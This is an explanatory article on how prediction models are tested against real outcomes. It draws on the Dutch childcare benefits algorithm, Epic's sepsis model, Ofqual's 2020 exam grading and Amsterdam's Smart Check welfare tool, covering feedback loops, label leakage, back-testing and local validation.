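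A random sample would show whether group B is really three times as risky. If staff drew 1,000 claims from each group, regardless of score or suspicion, and checked them all in the same way, they would find about 50 mistakes in each, give or take 14. If group B were three times as risky, they would find about 150 there.

Once the model is in use, it also influences which records the next version learns from. Suppose the office can make 4,000 checks a year and staff again find mistakes in 5% of the claims they check. If they divide the checks in proportion to the recorded mistakes, 1,000 go to group A and 3,000 to group B, and the record again shows 50 and 150 mistakes. If they start with the highest scores, as the Dutch office did, all 4,000 checks go to group B. The record then shows 200 mistakes in group B and none in group A, which makes the model look even better. A real model with dozens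 of indicators would not separate the groups so completely, but the feedback would work in the same direction.

### Did the Dutch model learn this way?

The ministry's letters contain evidence for such a loop. When staff built the model in 2013, they took some of the training cases from the forerunner of the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). The FSV was the tax administration's blacklist, a register of fraud signals that eventually covered about 270,000 people. No automatic link connected it to the model. Staff entered names by hand, and being selected by the model did not put someone on the blacklist by default. But people were on the register because somebody had suspected them, so they were not a random sample of claimants.

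Staff also put about half of the registered claimants on a watch list. For a long time afterwards, caseworkers checked every new claim and every change these people submitted, and the office used the conclusions as training examples. A single suspicion could therefore add examples for years.

Past corrections could also affect the model's inputs. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, the ministry's list of the childcare indicators, shows that in five of the six years from 2014 to 2019 the model used the number of debts a claimant still owed. Such debts could come from earlier checks, so a parent whose benefit the office had reclaimed in one year could get a higher score the next.

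There is also evidence against a runaway loop. The training data included some claims that staff had picked at random, although the state secretary gave neither their number nor their error rate. The citizenship indicator also lost influence over time because, according to the ministry, the model received more and more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. If the office had treated every unchecked claim as correct, as in the invented example, extra checks on foreigners would have strengthened the indicator. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent benefit model after April 2019.

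Removing the citizenship indicator did not make selection more equal. In November 2019, at the request of an advisory committee, the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year. The indicator had been gone for months, yet 21.2% of those claimants lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Some of them would not have been checked, since the office skipped claims without changes and those it had checked recently, but the share without Dutch nationality was almost the same as among the claimants it had checked over the previous years.

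Other indicators can carry the same information as nationality. One was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office included to estimate how long the person had lived in the Netherlands. Among the childcare claimants selected over the years, the median age of the number was 2 years, compared with 28 years for all claimants. The Ministerie van Financiën reported the link between the number's age and nationality in April 2022, more than two years after the office last ran the model.

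The office could have compared the highest-scoring claimants with everyone else in April 2013, the model's first month, using only that month's scores and data it already held. Later that year, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator and, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The data protection authority received tips about nationality in April and July 2017. The tax administration replied that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks, but the office's director admitted in April 2019 that this reply had been wrong or incomplete.

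A comparison of this kind shows unequal selection. To find out whether differences in real mistakes justified it, the office needed to check a random sample of claims, regardless of their scores. Checking 300 claims from people with Dutch nationality and 300 from people without it would have been enough to detect a threefold difference (15 mistakes against 45, if the lower rate were 5%; a later section covers the formulas). Those 600 checks would have equalled about 14% of the childcare claims that staff checked on the model's advice in an average year. Staff would have had to send everyone the same requests and reminders and record how much money each parent was really owed. Otherwise the sample would have repeated the faults of the training data.

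The ministry's 2022 analysis recommended random samples and control groups for future models. Palmen-Schlangen (2025), then the state secretary for benefits, told parliament that the successor model's criteria prevent it from selecting any group more often in an unfair or unexplained way, and that the criteria appeared to work. It is less clear what other agencies have done. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at eleven Dutch public bodies for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* and could not establish whether the bodies' selection tools rested on validated statistical research.

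### Did the algorithm cause the scandal?

The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the cabinet resigned the following month. The evidence supports blaming the algorithm for only part of this harm, though some accounts blame it for all of it.

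The model selected 20,022 people for childcare checks between 2014 and 2019, and the government has since recognised 4,451 of them as victims. Amnesty reports that 19,000 parents had already received compensation by June 2021, so fewer than a quarter of the recognised victims had been through a check that the model triggered in those years. Even for them, the model may not have caused the harm, because the office could have pursued the same parents in another way. But the figures leave out 2013 and other uses of the scores.

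Many of the other cases came from manual fraud hunts. From 2013 a joint team of the tax administration, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), investigated people it suspected of organising fraud, often childcare providers. Staff could then check the parents who used a provider under investigation. They also wrote and ran their own database searches by nationality, without using a model. Amnesty reports that a signal about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

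The model and the fraud hunts were not completely separate, though. The state secretary told parliament in December 2021 that the CAF investigations made no use of the model. The ministry corrected this in April 2022, because staff had added risk scores to the assessments that could lead to a CAF investigation. The tax administration had already told the data protection authority that the CAF team used the scores to see whether a signal involved many high-risk claims. PwC, an accounting firm, examined the wider sharing of scores with joint government teams and concluded in 2023 that this sharing had not directly led to benefits being cut or stopped.

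The scale of the harm came mainly from the rules on recovery. The tax administration reclaimed the whole benefit over small mistakes, which left parents with large debts. Those on low incomes owed the most because they had received the most. The administration was also supposed to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud work, which gave it a reason to demand more. Amnesty, citing the 2020 committee, reports that staff assumed intent or gross negligence whenever a parent labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000. The parent then lost the right to a payment plan. Of the 20,022 people the model selected, 2,023 were labelled fraudsters after their check.

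The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, let this continue by upholding the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. The 2020 committee criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration.

Dienst Toeslagen tested whether caseworkers treated cases selected by the model more harshly than other cases. Staff who had never handled such cases reviewed 1,200 files from the model and 1,200 from other checks, with two professors overseeing the work. The reviewers found no sign of harsher treatment. Caseworkers phoned the parent or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. When parents did not send the requested childcare documents, caseworkers sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and 14 of 197 from the comparison group.

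That result is weak evidence about how fair the treatment was, because the comparison claims also came from checks on people the office regarded as high-risk. But it does suggest that most of the harm came from how the office handled checks, however the claim was selected. The comparison could not be made for rent benefit, because caseworkers had requested documents in only 12 of those 600 cases.

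If the office had picked the same number of claims at random, the strict rules would still have ruined families, but a different and more varied group of them. If it had kept the model and applied proportionate rules, poor, single and foreign parents would still have faced discrimination, waiting longer for their money and answering more letters, but far fewer would have ended up with crippling debts.

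*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the second parliamentary inquiry's 2024 report, reached a similar view of the model. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the office had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. Amnesty describes the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal.

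In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported. The fine was for three violations: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using the citizenship indicator in the model, and using nationality in the fraud hunts. In April 2022 the authority imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over the blacklist. Both fines were for unlawful use of personal data, and neither depended on how often the model was wrong.

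## Validating a bought model on local records: the Epic sepsis model

The Dutch benefits office trained its model on its own files, but a hospital that buys a model gets one trained on other hospitals' patients, and the vendor may keep the details confidential. The hospital can still compare the model's scores with its own records of which patients developed sepsis, when, and what staff had already done about it. This is called external validation, and for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the results were much worse than Epic's own.

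Sepsis affects about 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Its common signs, such as fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count, also occur in other conditions. Doctors who suspect sepsis usually order a blood culture to look for bacteria and a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. They treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. An early warning could therefore save lives if it arrives before the doctor would have acted anyway.

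### From a score to an alert

Version 1 is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item from the patient's record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 100. The items include age, vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and medication. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

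Even a worrying score is therefore low. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, chose 6. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays three days gets 288 scores, and a single score of 6 or more is enough to trigger an alert.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

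| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, and specificity 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. The PPV was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. The formula from the first section gives the same answer, with a base rate of 6.6%:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] ≈ 0.12

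Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged about 38 hospitalisations for every patient whose treatment it might have speeded up.

### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Epic developed version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine. Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 study, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. He explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted any case a hospital billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.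 Hospitals bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would not be billed for it. Singh concluded that the model predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

A later result supports this explanation. Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, tested version 1 at another hospital, using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The hospitals differed in other ways too, so the method of identifying sepsis may not explain the whole difference in AUC.

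Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. At 2.15 the model picks up the order and the score jumps above 6. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with 45 minutes' warning, but the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that a predictor contains information that exists only because somebody has already partly recognised the outcome.

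Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations by changing which of the model's scores counted:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
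| Only those before the first order for a culture, lactate test, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria, so the last row describes the usual situation in which an alert could help, and there the model ranked patients no better than chance. The 0.87 in the top row is easy to misread. Of the stays the model flagged, 84% were false alarms, but University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the 0.87 as correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time.

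Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because early predictions are also based on less data. A typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record when treatment began and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. This suggests that more than half of the fall came from the difficulty of predicting early. Hospitals still had little reason to buy version 1, since a model without leaked information did about as well.

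### One model in nine hospitals

The same software can also perform differently on different patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes results for version 1 from nine hospitals in one network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of patients), and 0.72 at the two with the least (4% and 4.8%). Pooling these results with the two Michigan studies gave an AUC of 0.65.

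The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A likely reason is that many patients there have abnormal records for reasons other than sepsis. Chemotherapy, for instance, can cause fever and a low white cell count. Even a good result from a nearby hospital in the same network, using the same software, is therefore a poor substitute for a local test.

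### Epic's objection and the MetroHealth trial

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration hypothetical because the researchers had not done the tuning each hospital needs to do before launch. It argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

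The objection to the threshold is weak, because six was within Epic's recommended range and Michigan's own committee had chosen it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model, which caught a third of the cases at six, would have caught even fewer, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Singh replied that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or health systems.

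The 183 patients are a better argument for using the model. If each flagged patient took five minutes to review, finding one of the 183 would take about three hours of staff time, which might be worthwhile for a disease this deadly. But staff who see seven false alarms for every real case may stop paying attention, and an accuracy study can't show whether they would.

MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of the sepsis warning in its emergency department from August to December 2019. It assigned nearly 600 patients to either standard care or care with the warning switched on. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the system recorded the time of each alert for the 313 patients in standard care but did not show the alerts to staff. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours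 after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the standard care group. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

The alert in this trial appeared on screen and also sent a message to the emergency department's pharmacists, as PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis in the Emergency Department* describes. A pharmacist reviewed the chart, conferred with the doctor and, if they suspected sepsis, sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. The trial tested the score and the pharmacist together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and a hospital that bought only the on-screen alert could not count on the same result. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, by Burgin and colleagues, that found no improvement in time to antibiotics with Epic's model.

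Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that other researchers had tested the score "in isolation", not as hospitals would use it. That is a fair criticism of accuracy studies, but MetroHealth also suited the model. In a later study of a safety-net emergency department, which Tarabichi co-wrote, version 1 had an AUC of 0.77, well above the Michigan figure. The trial shows that a mediocre score can help where it ranks patients reasonably well and somebody has time to check each alert.

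### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of the model in November 2022. It adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before, so it can pick up combinations of signs that fixed weights miss. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, written by an international group of specialists, instead of billing codes. In hospital records, Sepsis-3 usually means that a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics and that the patient's organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own past patients, an option Epic calls localisation.

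All four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues had done this. The researchers followed 227,091 visits after the switch to version 2:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
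| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out under the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

These results are much better than those of version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. They also roughly match Epic's own figures for version 2, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

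A hospital cannot simply adopt a threshold chosen elsewhere. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. Epic's suggested starting point of 25 for evaluating version 2 would also have been too high for Michigan to reach 60%. At 25, the other three would have had more false alarms than necessary to reach 60%.

Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour because they vary a lot if a complete blood count is not yet back. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour, before any usable score existed. The last row of the table counts these patients as missed by multiplying the 60% by the share of cases that remained. This is harsh on the model, since many of them may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of its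 sepsis patients should know that the figure in Michigan was closer to 42% with these patients included.

Leakage also appears to be a smaller problem in version 2. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. The median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order.

Dutta and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. They concluded that performance did not drop significantly, and their results for cultures and antibiotics support this. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop matters because lactate was the first order in 47% of the Michigan sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied. A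 measure of precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients may also have changed, perhaps towards those ill enough to need the test.

The label depends on clinicians' decisions, whichever inputs the model uses. Under Sepsis-3, a patient with sepsis who never got a culture and antibiotics counts as a non-case, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. The Dutch model's training data had a similar gap, since staff recorded mistakes only in the claims they checked. Live alerts may also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

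### Scoring the stay or scoring each prediction

The AUCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case, based on whether the score passed the threshold at any time before sepsis. A nurse sees each alert separately. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on arrival, falls back, and passes it again on the third day, four hours before sepsis. Scoring by admission counts this patient as a correct prediction. Scoring by prediction, with an eight-hour window, counts the alert on arrival as false and the one on the third day as correct. If a patient who never develops sepsis sets off five separate alerts, scoring by admission counts one false alarm, but the nurse receives five.

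*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) applies both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. Version 2 of the model ran silently, without local training and with a threshold of 25.

| | By admission | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

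Scoring by admission makes the model look more accurate than it is, partly because it ignores false alerts that patients set off well before they developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also went home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had fewer chances to trigger a false alarm.

Other researchers found a smaller gap. Using locally trained models, Wong and colleagues report prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for a four-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for eight hours. The Boston researchers also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Most sepsis occurs early, so this removes the credit a model would get for ranking new arrivals above patients who have been in hospital for days. Even so, Wong and colleagues found a PPV of only 2% to 4% at the four-hour window, which means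 staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 alerts to catch one case.

A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by muting them for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence cut the total substantially, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. In the Boston data, the same silence lowered the prediction-level AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Many patients who later developed sepsis had set off an early false alarm, which blocked the later, useful alert. The silence does little harm if staff put the patient on a watch list after the early alarm, but if they dismiss it, they may get no further warning for eight hours.

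A hospital should score the model by admission if an alert adds the patient to a list for the rest of the stay, and by prediction if each alert sends someone to the bedside.

### Which definition, and which patients

Hospitals in the US use at least three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to records. Besides Sepsis-3, there is SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge the quality of hospital care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for counting cases. Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 visits and the same scores:

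| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at the best-balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning (hours) | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The AUC a hospital reports for version 2 depends on how it defines sepsis. It could report 0.94 using SEP-1, the Medicare measure, or 0.85 using the definition behind the national count. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC but not the highest PPV, because it identifies less than half as many cases as Sepsis-3. The 2021 Michigan study used a mixture of the two federal definitions, which is one reason not to compare its AUC of 0.63 directly with the version 2 figures.

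The choice of patients matters as much. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of visits were to the emergency department by people who then went home, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. These visits raise the AUC because it is easy to tell someone with a sprained ankle from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Scored by prediction, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The same effect probably helps explain the high figures at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less. The 2021 study covered only hospitalised patients, in whom sepsis is harder to predict.

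### Validating on local records

A hospital can do all of this itself, and the work by Dutta and colleagues is a good template. They trained the model on visits from January to May 2023, tested it on visits from March to August 2024 so that no patient visit appeared in both, and hid the scores from staff throughout. A full validation would go roughly as follows:

1. Decide who will receive the alert, what they will do about it and how much warning they need. This determines whether to score by admission or by prediction, and over what window.
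2. Choose a definition of sepsis and check it by hand. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random records. It is also worth having doctors read the charts of some patients who deteriorated without ever getting a culture or antibiotics, since the computed definitions cannot count them.
3. Run the model silently on every patient who would get a score in practice. If the supplier has retrained it on local data, use only visits from after the training period.
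4. Discard every score from after the first order for a culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids, and count patients who had no usable score as missed.
5. Calculate sensitivity, PPV and the number of alerts per day separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care, with the planned muting rule switched on.
6. Choose a threshold for each setting from these figures, and compare the result with a pass mark that the hospital wrote down beforehand.
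7. If the model passes, switch the alerts on for a random half of patients first, as MetroHealth did, and compare how soon each half gets antibiotics.

A daily count of alerts is a more practical pass mark than a PPV, because a manager can ask the nurses whether they could handle that many. Kamran and colleagues cite a PPV of 60% as a reasonable target, but at Mass General Brigham version 2 did not exceed 50% at any threshold. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity there, 9, would have flagged about 250 visits a day across the nine hospitals, 29 of them correctly. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, which would have flagged about 92 visits a day, 18 of them correctly.

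A silent test of the model can be short, because sepsis is common and the outcome is usually known within days. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month during the 2021 study, so running the model silently for one month would have placed its AUC within about 0.04 of 0.63, well below the 0.76 at the bottom of Epic's range. The two Houston hospitals had about 310 cases a month by their six-hour measure, enough to show within four weeks that the model caught roughly 15% of them, give or take 4 points.

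## From back-test to live pilot: England's 2020 exam grades and Amsterdam's Smart Check

A hospital can run a sepsis model without showing clinicians its output, and within days it learns which patients developed sepsis. Ofqual had no such check in 2020, because there were no exam results to show whether a grade was right. It could only back-test its method on an earlier year. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its welfare screening tool on live applications. Both systems did well on old data, but that data differed from what they later had to work with.

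### How Ofqual turned rankings into grades

Teachers' estimates were too generous to use unadjusted. Ofqual calculated that they would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university entry, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how each student would do on a good day. Teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting exact grades. In earlier research Ofqual cited, only about half of estimated grades were exactly right, but the correlation between estimates and results was 0.76 to 0.85. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings and, for most classes, replaced their grades.

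The method first looked up the grades a school's students had earned in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted those shares if the 2020 students had done better or worse in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, than the earlier ones:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (national prediction for the 2020 students − national prediction for the past students)

The national predictions show how students with the same GCSE results usually do across the country. The match rate is the proportion of students whose GCSE records could be found, taking the lower of the past and current figures. Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 students in 2020 and a match rate of 0.89:

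| | B or better | C or better | E or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past results at the school | 42.7% | 74.2% | 95.5% |
| National prediction, past students | 38.3% | 62.6% | 95.9% |
| National prediction, 2020 students | 43.7% | 68.1% | 97.5% |
| Predicted share for 2020 | 47.5% | 79.1% | 96.9% |
| Number of the 35 students | 17 | 28 | 34 |

The algorithm then assigned grades in the order the school had ranked its students. The top three got an A*, the next five an A, and so on. The 35th was ungraded because a few earlier students at the school had failed, whatever grade the teacher had estimated. A final national adjustment could still change the grades of students close to a boundary.

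### Small classes

Percentages based on a handful of past students are unreliable, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the number of past students, an average that falls closer to the smaller figure. When this average was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the method combined teachers' grades with the statistical prediction, and above 15 it used only the prediction.

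Because the A-level calculation used three years of past results, the cut-off affected smaller classes than it seems to. A school that entered three students every year had a harmonic mean of 4.5 and kept its teachers' grades. With eight students a year the harmonic mean was 12, so teachers' grades counted for 30%, and with ten it was 15, so they were not used.

Small classes did better because they kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. In Latin, 72% of schools and colleges had classes small enough for this, and the share of students with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, the figures were 9% and 0.4 points. Ofqual had foreseen this and could have cancelled out the generosity by marking down larger classes, but decided that this would be unfair to their students. That was a reasonable choice between two unfair options,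 but it made a student's grade depend partly on how many others had chosen the subject.

### What the back-test measured

In April and May 2020, Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 versions of the method by using each to predict 2019 grades from earlier years' data. The chosen version was among the most accurate and easier to run than most of its rivals. These are some of its A-level results, counting all schools:

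| Subject | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Even in history, the subject predicted most accurately, about a third of the grades were wrong. In 22 of the 55 subjects, fewer than half of the predictions were exactly right. Ofqual highlighted that in 51 subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade. That count excluded schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject, and including them lowers it to 41. Leaving them out was defensible, since the live system would rely more on teachers' grades there, but it meant nobody had tested the rule for small classes against real results.

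Ofqual argued that the grading model was about as accurate as ordinary exam marking, where a different examiner might also have given a different grade. This argument has some merit, because the 2019 grades were themselves imperfect and no method could have matched all of them.

The more serious criticism is that the back-test ranked students by their actual exam results instead of using teachers' rankings. Ofqual's technical report confirms that, because schools had submitted no rankings in 2019, Ofqual ranked each school's students by their marks in the exam the method was supposed to predict. Ofqual wrote that the "only limitation" of this substitute was tied marks, and later added that the comparison with marking held "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct".

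A made-up class of ten students shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the method correctly predicts how many students get each grade: two As, three Bs, three Cs, a D and an E. The teacher's ranking is also very close to the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

| Student | Grade the exam would have given | Teacher's rank | Grade awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | A |
| 2 | A | 3 | B |
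| 3 | B | 2 | A |
| 4 | B | 6 | C |
| 5 | B | 4 | B |
| 6 | C | 5 | B |
| 7 | C | 7 | C |
| 8 | C | 9 | D |
| 9 | D | 8 | C |
| 10 | E | 10 | E |

Six of the ten students get the wrong grade, although the class's total for each grade is right. The example is deliberately harsh because all the teacher's ranking mistakes fall at grade boundaries, and swapping two students within the same grade wouldn't change either one's grade. But a back-test that ranked the class by exam marks would have shown all ten grades as correct. Even with the teacher's ranking, 100% of the grades would be within one grade of the right one.

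Ofqual's main check for bias before launch had the same limitation. It compared predicted and actual results for whole schools with different proportions of girls, poorer students and ethnic minorities, and found only small effects. The comparison could not show whether teachers had ranked some students too low within a school.

Ofqual could have run a rough but more realistic test without new data. It could have shuffled the 2019 rankings until they matched the exam results only as closely as teachers' estimates usually do, then measured accuracy again. It could also have used teachers' predicted grades for university applicants, though these were coarse and included many ties.

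### The results and the reversal

Of the 718,276 A-level grades issued on 13 August, 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower than the teacher's estimate and 2.2% were higher. Most of the lowered results were one grade below the estimate, but 3.5% of all results (roughly 25,000) were two or more grades below.

Many of the lowered estimates must have been too generous, since 37.7% of the teachers' grades were A or A*, compared with 27.6% of the calculated grades. But nobody could tell which students had lost a grade they would have earned. The government abandoned the calculated grades four days later, just before GCSE results were due. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers the grades students received in the end.

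The exam boards could have looked for the worst errors before results day, because they had both the teachers' estimates and the algorithm's grades. For example, they could have picked 200 students at random from those whose algorithm grade was at least two grades below their teacher's estimate, and asked their schools for mock exams and coursework. A small team could have checked this evidence in a few days and found out whether it supported the teachers' estimates.

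### How Amsterdam prepared

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the first screening of welfare applications, where a caseworker decides which ones to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a real problem in a higher share of them.

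Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. The city gave the journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data, but returned only totals because of privacy law. It could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but the results were substantively the same.

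Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised a person's score. Its 15 data points included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

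The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and paid the consultancy Deloitte €35,000 for its work. Deloitte and the city's personal data commission approved, but the Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer data points, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

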